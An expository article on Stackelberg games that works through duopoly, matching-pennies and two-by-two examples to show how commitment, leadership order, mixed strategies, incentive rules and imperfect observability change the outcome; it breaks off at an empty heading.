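# Stackelberg games with opposed objectives: how to model a leader and a follower whose best choices depend on each other

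## The circular dependency and how a first move removes it

A Stackelberg game is a mathematical model of two decision-makers who choose one after the other. The leader commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will see it and then choose their own best response. The model is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published the idea in 1934. Economists first used it for markets with two producers. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2026), in *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization*, list many later uses, including setting prices, setting road tolls, and deciding which sites police should guard before an attacker picks a target.

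The model belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Each decision-maker, called a player, has a set of actions and a payoff for every combination of the players' actions. The payoff is a number, and higher is better for that player. A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as a coin toss between two of them, and its payoff is an average weighted by probability. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player.

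Neither player's best response is defined until the other player's strategy is fixed. This circular dependency is the best-response loop. It matters mostly when the players' objectives conflict, because it does no harm if they want the same thing and can agree on it.

In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so the players' interests are fully opposed: whatever one gains, the other loses. In a nonzero-sum game, the total varies and the players' interests are only partly opposed. For example, two firms in the same market would each like the other to sell less, but both would earn more if both sold less. Most applications of Stackelberg models are nonzero-sum, so "opposed objectives" includes partly opposed ones.

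### Two firms that choose at the same time

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Firm 1 produces x units, firm 2 produces y units, and the market price is 12 − x − y. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) solves the general version of this duopoly, with any linear demand and any constant unit cost.

Firm 1 earns (12 − x − y)x. For a fixed y this is a parabola in x with a single peak, and the peak lies where the derivative, 12 − 2x − y, equals zero. So firm 1's best response is

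x = 6 − y/2,

and by symmetry firm 2's is y = 6 − x/2. (If the other firm floods the market with more than 12 units, the best output is zero.) Neither formula gives a number by itself. Firm 1 needs y, and y depends on x.

One approach is to find outputs that satisfy both formulas. Substituting the second into the first gives x = 6 − (6 − x/2)/2, or x = 3 + x/4, so x = 4. Then y is also 4, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because each is a best response to the other, so neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. The choices still depend on each other, since 4 is a good choice for firm 1 only because firm 2 also chooses 4.

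One old explanation for why the firms end up there is that they adjust to each other in turn. If firm 1 starts at its monopoly output of 6, firm 2's best response is 3. Firm 1 then answers with 4.5, firm 2 with 3.75, firm 1 with 4.125, and firm 2 with 3.9375. Each step halves the distance from 4 and puts the new output on the other side of it. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot drew this staircase for two owners of identical mineral springs and described the reactions as "constantly declining in amplitude" until they reach the point where the two response curves cross.

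Cournot saw that these steps lead toward the equilibrium only if the curves cross in the right way. If the two curves were interchanged, the same steps would lead away from it. He showed that this can't happen with the springs, and the numbers above illustrate his argument. Firm 1 stops producing only when firm 2 sells 12 units, enough to drive the price to zero. Firm 2 would never want to sell more than 6, even if it were the only seller. Because 12 is greater than 6, the curves must cross in the way that leads toward the equilibrium.

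Cournot also explained why the owners don't simply share the monopoly profit. If each firm produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18 instead of 16. But if one firm produces 3, the other's best response is to produce 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the first with 13.5. Each firm has a reason to break the arrangement, so Cournot thought only a formal engagement could maintain it. The firms' interests are partly common because both prefer (3, 3) to (4, 4), but without something to bind them, neither can rely on the other to keep producing 3.

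### Alternation can go round for ever

Matching pennies is a harder case than the duopoly. Two players, Even and Odd, each turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins Odd's coin if the two match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. The winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is −1, so the game is zero-sum. If Even starts with heads, Odd's best response is tails. Even then switches to tails, Odd switches to heads, and Even returns to heads, which starts the cycle again. No pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because in every outcome the loser would do better by switching.

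The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but alternating between pure best responses never finds it. If Odd plays heads and tails with equal probability, both of Even's actions have an average payoff of zero, so Even has no reason to prefer either. The same is true for Odd when Even plays heads and tails with equal probability.

A modeler might try to solve such a game by solving for one player, then the other, and repeating until neither player's choice changes. If this procedure cycles, an equilibrium may still exist. If it stops, it has found a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once, not the leader's best commitment, even if the code labels the players "leader" and "follower".

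### One firm goes first

Now let firm 1 fix its output before firm 2 chooses, in a way that firm 2 can see and firm 1 cannot undo. Firm 2 faces the same problem as before and solves it the same way, with y = 6 − x/2. The change is all on firm 1's side. It no longer has to guess y, because it knows which y will follow from each x. Substituting the response into firm 1's profit gives

(12 − x − (6 − x/2))x = (6 − x/2)x = 6x − x²/2.

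The follower's output has dropped out. What remains is an ordinary maximization in one variable, with derivative 6 − x, and the answer is x = 6. Firm 2 then produces 3, the price is 3, and the profits are 18 for the leader and 9 for the follower. Some neighbouring choices show the shape of the leader's problem:

| Leader's output | Follower's response | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
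|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The circular dependency disappears because the choice of the follower, firm 2, is now a known function of firm 1's choice, x, rather than an unknown number. Before anyone moves, firm 1 can work out how firm 2 would respond to every possible x, then choose the best x given those responses.

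The leader produces more than 4 because expanding costs it less revenue than it would if both firms chose at once. When they choose at once, firm 1 takes y as fixed, and each extra unit it sells lowers the price by one. When firm 1 leads, each extra unit makes the follower cut back by half a unit, so the price falls by only a half. Compared with the simultaneous outcome, the leader's profit rises by 2 and the follower's falls by 7, while buyers pay 3 instead of 4.

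At outputs of 6 and 3, only the follower, firm 2, is best-responding. Firm 1's best response to an output of 3 is 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. So (6, 3) is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and firm 1 would want to revise its choice once firm 2 had settled on 3. If firm 1 could do so, firm 2 would foresee the revision and would not produce 3, and each firm's choice would again depend on the other's. The leader's extra profit therefore depends on commitment, which in these models means making a choice that the leader cannot revise after the follower has responded.

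### The two-by-two game

The same effect appears in a game small enough to check by eye, which Conitzer (2016) uses in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* to show the advantage of commitment. The leader picks Up or Down, the follower picks Left or Right, and each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

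Suppose first that the players choose at the same time. Up is strictly dominant for the leader, meaning it is better whatever the follower does, since 1 beats 0 on the left and 3 beats 2 on the right. The follower can work this out, so it expects Up and picks Left for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The outcome, (1, 1), is the only Nash equilibrium.

Now let the leader commit. If it commits to Up, the follower picks Left and the result is (1, 1) again. If it commits to Down, the follower compares 0 on the left with 1 on the right and picks Right, which gives (2, 1). The leader doubles its payoff by binding itself to an action that is worse for it in both columns. It gains because the commitment moves the follower to the other column. (A leader able to commit to a mixed strategy can do better still.)

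Merely announcing Down would not work. As Conitzer points out, the leader would always gain 1 by switching back to Up, so the follower would anticipate the switch and play Left anyway. Conitzer states that a Stackelberg model requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving.

In the duopoly, moving first both removes the circular dependency and changes the outcome. The two-by-two game separates these effects. Because Up is dominant, the simultaneous game was already easy to solve and had hardly any circular dependency to remove, but commitment still changed the outcome. Unlike firm 2 in the duopoly, the follower lost nothing. Removing the dependency also need not help the leader. In matching pennies, if Even has to show a coin first, the dependency disappears and Odd wins every time.

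### A problem inside a problem

Written generally, the leader chooses x, the follower chooses y, and each has an objective that depends on both. The leader's problem is to

maximize F(x, y) over the permitted x, where y maximizes f(x, y) over the choices that x leaves open to the follower.

This is a bilevel program, an optimization problem with another optimization problem among its constraints. In the duopoly, F is (12 − x − y)x and f is (12 − x − y)y. The inner problem had a simple formula for its solution, so substitution was enough to solve the whole problem. Often there is no such formula, and sometimes the follower has several equally good responses, in which case the model needs a rule for choosing among them.

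Removing the inner problem gives what Beck and colleagues call the single-level relaxation, in which the leader also picks y, subject to both players' constraints but ignoring the follower's objective. In the duopoly, the leader would then set x to 6 and y to 0 and earn 36. This profit is an upper bound on what the leader can get, but producing 6 is a poor plan because firm 2, choosing for itself, would respond with 3 and cut the leader's profit in half.

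Even when both players have the same objective, letting a follower choose one of the variables can change the solution if the players face different constraints. Beck and colleagues give a small example in which both players want y as large as possible. The leader picks x between 0 and 2, the follower may choose any non-negative y up to the smaller of 1 + x and 3 − x, and the leader alone must keep y at or below 1.5. If the leader controlled both variables, any x from 0.5 to 1.5 would be optimal, with y at 1.5. With a follower, only x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 are optimal. At x = 1, the follower would choose y = 2, because the limit of 1.5 applies only to the leader.

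### Where the model came from and how to read it

Cournot had the response curves in 1838, more than a century before John Nash gave equilibrium its general form in 1950. Von Stackelberg (1934) returned to the two-seller problem in *Market Structure and Equilibrium* because economists still disagreed about it. Economists had a clear account of monopoly and of markets with many competitors, where no individual can affect the price, but not of the market forms in between, where the best-response loop arises. Stackelberg changed Cournot's duopoly by making the firms unequal and letting one of them take the other's response into account.

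The general mathematical form came much later. Bracken and McGill (1973), in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, studied optimization problems whose constraints contain other optimization problems. Beck and colleagues credit them with the first use of this bilevel formulation, in a military application about finding the cheapest mix of weapons. Operations researchers then took up the subject, which is why game theorists write about leaders and followers while optimizers write about upper and lower levels.

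Salas distinguishes three ways to interpret the resulting model. All three lead to the same equations but make different assumptions about the situation being modeled.

In the interpretation closest to Stackelberg's own, the game is hierarchical and the leader is the player who can anticipate the other's reaction. Taken literally, this seems too weak, because anticipation is useful mainly when the follower reacts to a choice the leader has already fixed. Both firms in the duopoly can compute each other's response function, but if they choose at the same moment, this knowledge is of little use, since an output of 6 is good only if the other firm responds with 3.

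In a sequential game, the leader moves, the follower observes and reacts, and the analyst works backwards from the last move. Working backwards also rules out empty threats. Firm 2 might warn that it will produce 6 and drive the price to zero unless firm 1 keeps its output down to 4. But once firm 1 has produced 6, carrying out the threat would reduce firm 2's profit from 9 to zero, so firm 1 can ignore it. Game theorists later formalised this idea as subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's plan to be a best response from each point of the game onwards. The economist Eric Maskin noted, in a comment on the English translation of von Stackelberg's book, that the model had anticipated the concept by many years.

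Salas's remaining interpretation replaces the game with a single optimization problem, the leader's, which contains a model of how the follower will react. The follower need not know that anyone is playing, so this interpretation suits a toll agency facing thousands of drivers or a shop facing its customers. The leader's model then has to be justified, because the formula 6 − x/2 is an estimate of firm 2's behaviour, and the profit of 18 is a forecast that holds only if firm 2 behaves that way.

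## Choosing the leader and what it commits to

The outcome of a Stackelberg model depends on which party leads and what that party can commit to, so the modeler has to decide both. In the two-by-two game, the outcome is (1, 1) when the players choose at once. The row player can earn 2 instead by leading and committing to Down. If the column player leads, the row player responds to either column with Up, so the column player chooses Left and the outcome is still (1, 1). *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) gives another small game in which swapping the roles changes the equilibrium, and raises the question of whether some multi-agent learning systems performed poorly only because their designers had fixed the order of moves in advance.

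### Three tests for the leader

A party is the leader if it meets three conditions: it fixes its strategy first, the other party sees that strategy before choosing, and the first party cannot revise it afterwards. Suppose two builders submit sealed bids for a contract, one on Monday and one on Friday. The Friday bidder cannot see the Monday bid, so the game is simultaneous. Even if the Monday bid were published, the Monday bidder would not be the leader if the rules let both builders amend their bids until the deadline. A firm that has built a factory in plain view, with no other use for the building, meets all three conditions. A large firm may find the conditions easier to meet, but size alone does not make it the leader.

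Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, define the leader as the player who announces a strategy first, even in games where the follower has to act before the leader does. For example, an electricity company that publishes a tariff in January and sends out bills in March acts after its customers have used the power. The company is still the leader because its tariff set the price of each level of use in advance.

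If the facts don't show who moves first, the modeller can solve the game with each party leading and again with simultaneous choices, then see how much the answers differ. The answers are the same for one large class of games.

### When the order makes no difference

In a zero-sum game with finitely many actions, a player who can use mixed strategies gets the same average payoff from leading, following or choosing at the same time. Suppose player 1 leads and commits to a mixed strategy σ. Because the game is zero-sum, player 2's best response is the action b that leaves player 1 with the least. Player 1 therefore gets

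max over σ of (min over b of u(σ, b)),

where u is player 1's average payoff. If player 1 follows instead, player 2 commits to a mixed strategy τ, expecting player 1 to choose the best action a against it, and player 1 gets

min over τ of (max over a of u(a, τ)).

When the objectives are opposed, a player can do at least as well by following as by leading, because the follower knows the leader's commitment before choosing. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the player's best guaranteed payoffs from leading and following are equal in a finite game if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Game theorists call this common payoff the value of the game.

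The theorem requires mixed strategies, as rock-paper-scissors shows. A leader who commits to rock loses every round because the follower plays paper. If the leader instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the follower still plays paper, but the leader loses only a quarter of a point per round on average. If the leader plays each action a third of the time, every response gives an average of zero, so the follower gains nothing from knowing the strategy. Conitzer adds the obvious exception that a leader should play rock against an opponent who always plays scissors.

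In a finite zero-sum game, the analyst can use whichever order of moves is easier to solve, and a player has no reason to spend money on the ability to commit. Neither conclusion carries over to games where the players' interests partly coincide.

### When following is the better place

Whether a firm should want to lead depends on whether the firms compete on quantity or price. The leader in the quantity duopoly earned 18 and the follower 9, but if the same kind of firms compete on price, the follower does better.

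Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, again without costs. Each firm sells 12 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's, so it earns p(12 − 2p + q). The derivative with respect to p, 12 − 4p + q, is zero at p = 3 + q/4, so each firm raises its price by a quarter of any increase in its rival's. If both firms choose at once, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

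If firm 1 leads, it substitutes the response into its own profit and maximizes

p(12 − 2p + 3 + p/4) = 15p − 7p²/4.

The leader's best price is 30/7, or about 4.29, and the follower responds with a price of about 4.07. The leader sells 7.5 units and earns about 32.1, and the follower sells about 8.1 units and earns about 33.2.

| | Leader's profit | Profit if both choose at once | Follower's profit |
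|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity duopoly | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Price duopoly | 32.1 | 32 | 33.2 |

*Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) explains this ranking with an argument that holds for any two identical firms in this kind of market. If both firms charged the leader's price of 4.29, each would earn about 33.06. The follower earns slightly more by undercutting the leader. This takes customers from the leader, so its profit falls below 33.06, but it stays above 32 because the leader could have earned 32 by charging 4. The leader's higher price raises both firms' profits, but the follower gets most of the gain.

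The two rows of the table cover the possibilities for the usual symmetric duopolies. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that the follower earns either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play, so both firms always want the same role. His proof requires a single symmetric Nash equilibrium and that a best-responding player's payoff either always rises or always falls as the rival's choice increases.

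The result for prices can fail when the firms' costs differ. *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (Amir and Stepanova, 2006) showed that a firm with a large enough cost advantage over its rival gains from moving first. Private information can also reverse the ranking for quantities, since a leader's output may reveal what the leader knows about demand. *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly* (2026) cites work by Cumbul (2021) in which the last firm to move may earn more than the leader for this reason.

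### When the players choose the order

If both firms want the same role, something has to determine who gets it. Von Stackelberg doubted that theory could settle this. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) made timing part of the game and proposed two versions, which later work still uses.

In the first version, called observable delay, each firm announces whether it will act early or late, and the firms then choose their outputs or prices in the announced order. In the quantity duopoly, a firm that announces "early" gets 18 instead of 16 if its rival is late, and 16 instead of 9 if its rival is early. Both therefore announce "early" and end up in the simultaneous game. In the price duopoly, a firm prefers to be late if its rival is early (33.2 against 32) and early if its rival is late (32.1 against 32). This gives two equilibria in pure strategies, one with each firm as leader. The slopes of the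 response curves, which fall in the quantity duopoly and rise in the price duopoly, are not enough to predict the order of moves, as a counterexample in Amir (1995), *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, shows. The prediction also requires each player's payoff to always rise or always fall as the other player's action increases.

The second version, action commitment, is riskier. A firm either fixes its output in the first period, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or waits to see what its rival does. In the quantity duopoly, a firm that commits to 6 earns 18 if its rival waits, but if both commit to 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Again there are two equilibria with a leader, one for each firm. In a third equilibrium, both commit to 4, but Hamilton and Slutsky discounted it because waiting is never worse than committing to 4 and is sometimes better.

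Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, chose the leader by comparing the risk of two equilibria, one with each player leading. They used risk dominance, a criterion developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. When each player has only two options, the criterion multiplies what each player would lose by deviating alone and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. Suppose firm 1 in the quantity duopoly has no costs and firm 2 has a cost of 1 per unit, and each can either commit to its leader's output or wait. If firm 1 leads, it would lose about 2.35 by waiting, and firm 2 would lose about 7.56 by committing as well, so the product is about 17.8. If firm 2 leads, the losses are about 1.39 and 9, and the product is 12.5. The product is larger when firm 1 leads, so the criterion selects the firm with lower costs as leader.

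This shortcut leaves out the other outputs the firms could commit to. Van Damme and Hurkens solved the full game and found the same leader. They also found that the shortcut gives the wrong leader when firms set prices. In the full price game, the low-cost firm leads again, although both firms would rather follow. The high-cost firm gains more from following, so it waits longer to commit.

Laboratory subjects don't behave much as these theories predict. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, ran the action-commitment game with quantities and found that outcomes with one leader and one follower were extremely rare, while simultaneous-play outcomes were common. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested observable delay, where theory predicts that everyone moves early, but a substantial share of subjects chose to move late. These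 theories are a weak basis for naming a leader in a real market, and evidence that one party passes the three tests is a better one.

### What the leader can commit to

After choosing the leader, the modeler has to decide how strong its commitment is. The two-by-two game shows how this affects the leader's payoff. Its payoffs, with the leader's first, are (1, 1) for Up-Left, (3, 0) for Up-Right, (0, 0) for Down-Left and (2, 1) for Down-Right. The leader gets 1 without any commitment and 2 by committing to the pure action Down.

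Now suppose it commits to a mixed strategy, playing Up with probability p and Down otherwise. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it picks Right as long as p is below one half. The leader then earns

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

At p = 0.49 the leader gets 2.49, and its payoff approaches 2.5 as p rises toward one half. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the result depends on how it breaks the tie. Above one half the follower switches to Left and the leader gets only p. The leader prefers Up to Down, and needs to play Down only often enough to keep the follower choosing Right.

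A mixed commitment works only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the follower could see the result, it would play Left after Up and Right after Down, and the leader's average payoff would be between 1 and 2. Tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to is therefore never better than committing to the best single action, as Conitzer points out. A mixed commitment suits a leader who plays the same game many times. For example, a transport authority that inspects one train in ten can let passengers learn the rate without telling them which trains it will inspect. It must keep to that rate even on days when it would prefer not to.

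An even stronger commitment is a rule that makes the leader's action depend on the follower's. Suppose the follower acts first and the leader sees its move. The leader announces that it will play Down after Left, and that after Right it will play Up with probability 0.99 and Down with probability 0.01. Left gives the follower 0 and Right gives it 0.01, so it picks Right, and the leader earns 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 2 = 2.99. By lowering the probability of Down after Right, the leader can get as close as it likes to 3, its highest payoff in the game.

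| Commitment | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Pure action | 2 | 1 | The follower sees the action and the leader cannot take it back |
| Mixed strategy | 2.5 | 0.5 | The follower knows the probabilities but not the draw |
| Rule | Nearly 3 | Nearly 0 | The leader sees the follower's move and then does what it announced |

The pure commitment raises the players' combined payoff from 2 to 3. A stronger commitment leaves the total at 3, so the follower loses whatever the leader gains from it.

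The rule also requires the strongest commitment from the leader. If the follower did pick Left, the leader would have to play Down and get 0, when Up would give it 1. Ho and colleagues warn that a penalty that also hurts the leader may not be believable.

### Rules when the choices are numbers

Ho and colleagues called games of this kind reversed Stackelberg problems. Others call them "reverse" or "inverse" Stackelberg games, and control engineers often call the leader's rule an incentive strategy. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives an example in which both players minimize costs. The leader picks x and has cost (y − 5)² + x². The follower picks y and has cost x² + y² − xy. The leader would like x = 0 and y = 5, which would make its cost zero.

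If the leader can commit only to a number, the follower responds with y = x/2. The leader's best choice is then x = 2, the follower responds with 1, and the leader's cost is 20. Under the rule x = 2y − 10, the follower's cost becomes

3y² − 30y + 100,

which is lowest at y = 5. The rule then sets x to 0, and the leader gets exactly what it wanted.

The slope of 2 comes from the follower's costs at the leader's ideal point. At that point, a small increase in y raises the follower's cost by 10 per unit, and a small increase in x lowers it by 5 per unit. If x rises by 2 whenever y rises by 1, the two effects cancel and the follower has no reason to move in either direction. This is the usual way to build such a rule. Zheng and Başar (1982) describe it as first finding the best result the leader could attain, then finding a rule that attains it.

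In this example, the follower's cost is 3 when the leader commits to a number and 25 under the rule. The follower accepts 25 because every other choice would be worse for it under the rule. If it went back to y = 1, the leader would set x to −8 and the follower's cost would be 73. Groot and colleagues note that contract theory, the branch of economics about agreements between a principal and an agent, normally lets the agent reject a bad offer, while most reverse Stackelberg models have no such condition. A modeller who leaves it out should be sure that the follower cannot refuse to take part.

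How far a rule can push the follower depends on the payoff the follower can guarantee itself. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (2014) finds this limit using an auxiliary zero-sum game, in which the follower maximizes its payoff and the leader tries only to minimize it. In the two-by-two game, the leader can hold the follower to 0 whichever move the follower makes, so the leader can take nearly everything.

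Rules are also useful when the follower knows something the leader doesn't. Ho and colleagues give the example of a government that wants to divide the cost of a public project in proportion to the benefit each participant receives. The government can't check these benefits, and participants who expect to pay in proportion to what they report have a reason to underreport. It needs a rule that makes honest reporting in each participant's interest.

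### Commitments to pay

A leader can also promise to pay the follower. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026) observes that earlier work on incentive strategies generally ignored the cost of the incentive to the leader. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), the leader commits to a strategy and to a payment the follower will receive if a given outcome occurs, and the full payment is deducted from the leader's payoff.

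With a pure action, the smallest payment that works is easy to find. It equals the difference between what the follower could get from its best response and what it gets from the action the leader wants. In the two-by-two game this gives:

| Outcome the leader wants | Leader's payoff before paying | Payment needed | Leader's payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Up-Right | 3 | 1 | 2 |
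| Down-Left | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Down-Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best result is still 2, so payments add nothing to a pure commitment here, and they don't improve a mixed one either. If the leader plays Up with a probability p above one half, it has to pay 2p − 1 to keep the follower on Right. Its payoff is then 2 + p − (2p − 1) = 3 − p, which is less than 2.5, because the payment rises twice as fast as the leader's gain from playing Up more often.

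But the second row of the table shows that payments can replace the commitment to an action. If the leader promises to pay the follower slightly more than 1 for playing Right, whatever the leader itself plays, then Right is better for the follower in both rows, and Up remains better for the leader in both columns. The leader earns almost 2 without committing to Down. This is easier for a leader whose promises to pay are enforceable but whose promises to act are not.

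In other games the leader needs both kinds of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give one in which the leader chooses between Top and Bottom and the follower has three actions. Each cell again gives the leader's payoff first:

| Follower's action | If the leader plays Top | If the leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom-Middle, where the leader gets 0, and the leader can get a positive payoff only if the follower plays Left. Suppose the leader commits to playing Top one third of the time and to paying the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom-Left. The follower then gets 2/3 from each of its three actions. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it plays Left and the leader earns 1/3. Without the payment, the follower prefers Right to Left unless the leader always plays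 Top, which earns the leader −1. If the leader doesn't commit to playing Top some of the time, the follower prefers Middle to Left unless the leader pays at least 2, which is all the leader could gain.

### Why a mixed commitment never hurts

A leader who commits to a pure strategy can do worse than in the simultaneous game, as happens when it commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors or shows its coin first in matching pennies. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, with one follower, an optimal mixed commitment gives the leader at least as much as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

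If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader can do at least as well by committing as in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose the leader commits to its own strategy from an equilibrium. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is still a best response, so the follower picks the best response that suits the leader most. This is at least as good for the leader as the follower's equilibrium mixture, and another commitment may be better still. Von Stengel and Zamir also treat games where the follower breaks ties against the leader. The leader's payoff may then lie anywhere in an interval, which they show compares favourably with the range of its equilibrium payoffs.

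The theorem also covers correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Traffic lights work roughly like this. Conitzer explains why the leader does at least as well by committing. The leader's best correlated equilibrium maximizes its payoff subject to two sets of conditions, one to make the leader obey and one to make the follower obey. A committed leader doesn't need the first set, and removing conditions can't lower the maximum.

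The leader can do without the mediator. Each recommendation the follower might receive corresponds to a mixed strategy of the leader, and the recommended action is a best response to that strategy. The leader's overall payoff is an average across these recommendations, so at least one recommendation gives the leader that payoff or more. The leader can commit to the corresponding mixed strategy.

The theorem compares leading with simultaneous play, not with following, so it gives a firm in the price duopoly no reason to prefer leading to following. In that game, leading beats simultaneous play by 0.1 and following by 1.2. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

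### A solution concept or a different game

Conitzer (2016) used these results to make a more philosophical argument about solution concepts, such as Nash equilibrium, which define what counts as solving a game. One could treat the optimal mixed commitment as another solution concept and apply it directly to a table of payoffs. Or one could insist that commitment changes the game, so that the table no longer describes it, and that the new game needs only the familiar subgame perfect equilibrium.

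For pure commitments, Conitzer thinks most game theorists would take the second view, and he does not object to it. The new game is a small tree in which the leader picks Up or Down, and the follower sees this choice and picks Left or Right. With mixed commitments the tree is still correct, but the leader's first move has infinitely many branches, one for each probability of playing Up.

Nobody can write that tree down, and approximating it doesn't help much, because a leader with ten actions has about 4.3 trillion mixed strategies even if it uses only whole percentages. Linear programs that work directly on the payoff table find the exact answer quickly. Conitzer also argues that the tree makes connections between solutions harder to see. In zero-sum games, the optimal mixed commitment is the same as von Neumann's maximin strategy, so optimal commitment and Nash equilibrium are two different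 ways to extend maximin to other games. And in many games where a defender guards targets against an attacker, every optimal mixed commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. That result is awkward to state using the tree, which treats the two strategies as solutions of different games.

Conitzer's best argument is probably the comparison with correlated equilibrium. One could also define that concept away, as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes the mediator's signals, but game theorists treat it as a concept in its own right because that is useful. He wants to keep both views, and grants that the game tree may give the better justification for expecting players to behave as the solution predicts.

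He seems right about computation and proofs, but someone building a model has more reason to start from the tree. A payoff table is the same whether or not anyone can commit, so a modeller can easily apply the formula for an optimal commitment to a leader who cannot commit. To draw the tree, the modeller has to write down who moves when and what each player has seen by then.

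## Checking that the commitment is seen and kept

The conditions for commitment rarely hold perfectly in practice. Followers misread what they see, don't look, or see only a sample of the leader's actions, and leaders can undo most commitments if they accept some loss. Some of these flaws barely change the model's solution, while others can eliminate the leader's advantage even when they are tiny.

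### A small error in what the follower sees

Before the 1990s, models of commitment usually assumed that the leader moves first and that the follower sees the move perfectly. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) kept the first assumption but relaxed the second. Its example is the two-by-two game with slightly different payoffs, so its argument also works with the payoffs used so far.

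The leader picks Up or Down and cannot change the choice. The follower then receives a signal of that choice, which is correct 99% of the time. Is there an equilibrium in which the leader always plays Down and earns 2?

If the leader always played Down in equilibrium, the follower would be certain of Down, attribute any Up signal to error, and play Right after either signal. The leader would then get 3 from playing Up instead of 2 from playing Down, and so would switch to Up. Always playing Down is therefore not an equilibrium.

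Always playing Up is an equilibrium. The follower is sure that the leader has played Up, so it dismisses any Down signal as an error and plays Left. The leader gets 1 from Up and would get 0 from Down, so it stays with Up. This is the outcome of the simultaneous game, and it is the only equilibrium in pure strategies. The argument doesn't depend on the 99% figure, so it also applies to a signal that is wrong once in a million times. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

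### The reply with mixed strategies

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. His game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small.

To find it, suppose the leader plays Down with probability q. The follower wants to play Right after Down and Left after Up, and is indifferent when the two are equally likely. The leader plays Up and is read correctly with probability (1 − q) × 0.99, and plays Down but is misread as Up with probability q × 0.01. These are equal at q = 0.99, which makes the follower indifferent after an Up signal. After a Down signal, the follower is almost certain the leader played Down, so it plays Right.

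The leader must also be indifferent, or it wouldn't mix. Let r be the probability that the follower plays Right after an Up signal. The leader's payoffs are

Down: 2(0.99 + 0.01r)

Up: 1 + 2(0.01 + 0.99r).

The leader earns the same payoff from either action, about 1.99, when r = 0.96/1.96, or about 0.49. Here the leader picks one action, which it cannot revise, rather than committing to the 99% mixture. The 99% is the follower's correct estimate of the probability that this action is Down.

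There is a third equilibrium, in which the leader hardly ever plays Down:

| Probability of Down | Follower after a Down signal | Follower after an Up signal | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Left | Left | 1 |
| 1% | Right 51% of the time | Left | 1.01 |
| 99% | Right | Right 49% of the time | 1.99 |

With three equilibria, the leader's payoff depends on which one the players expect, and theory alone doesn't settle which that will be. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one with a payoff of 1.99. But *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that Oechssler and Schlag (2000) found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied led to the simultaneous outcome.

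The signal also has to be reasonably accurate. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example at different levels of accuracy and found that the high-commitment equilibrium exists only when the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. In the two-by-two game, the leader earns 1.875 in that equilibrium at 90% accuracy and 1.5 at 75%. Between 50% and 75%, the only equilibrium is the one in which the leader earns 1.

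### Why a little doubt helps the leader

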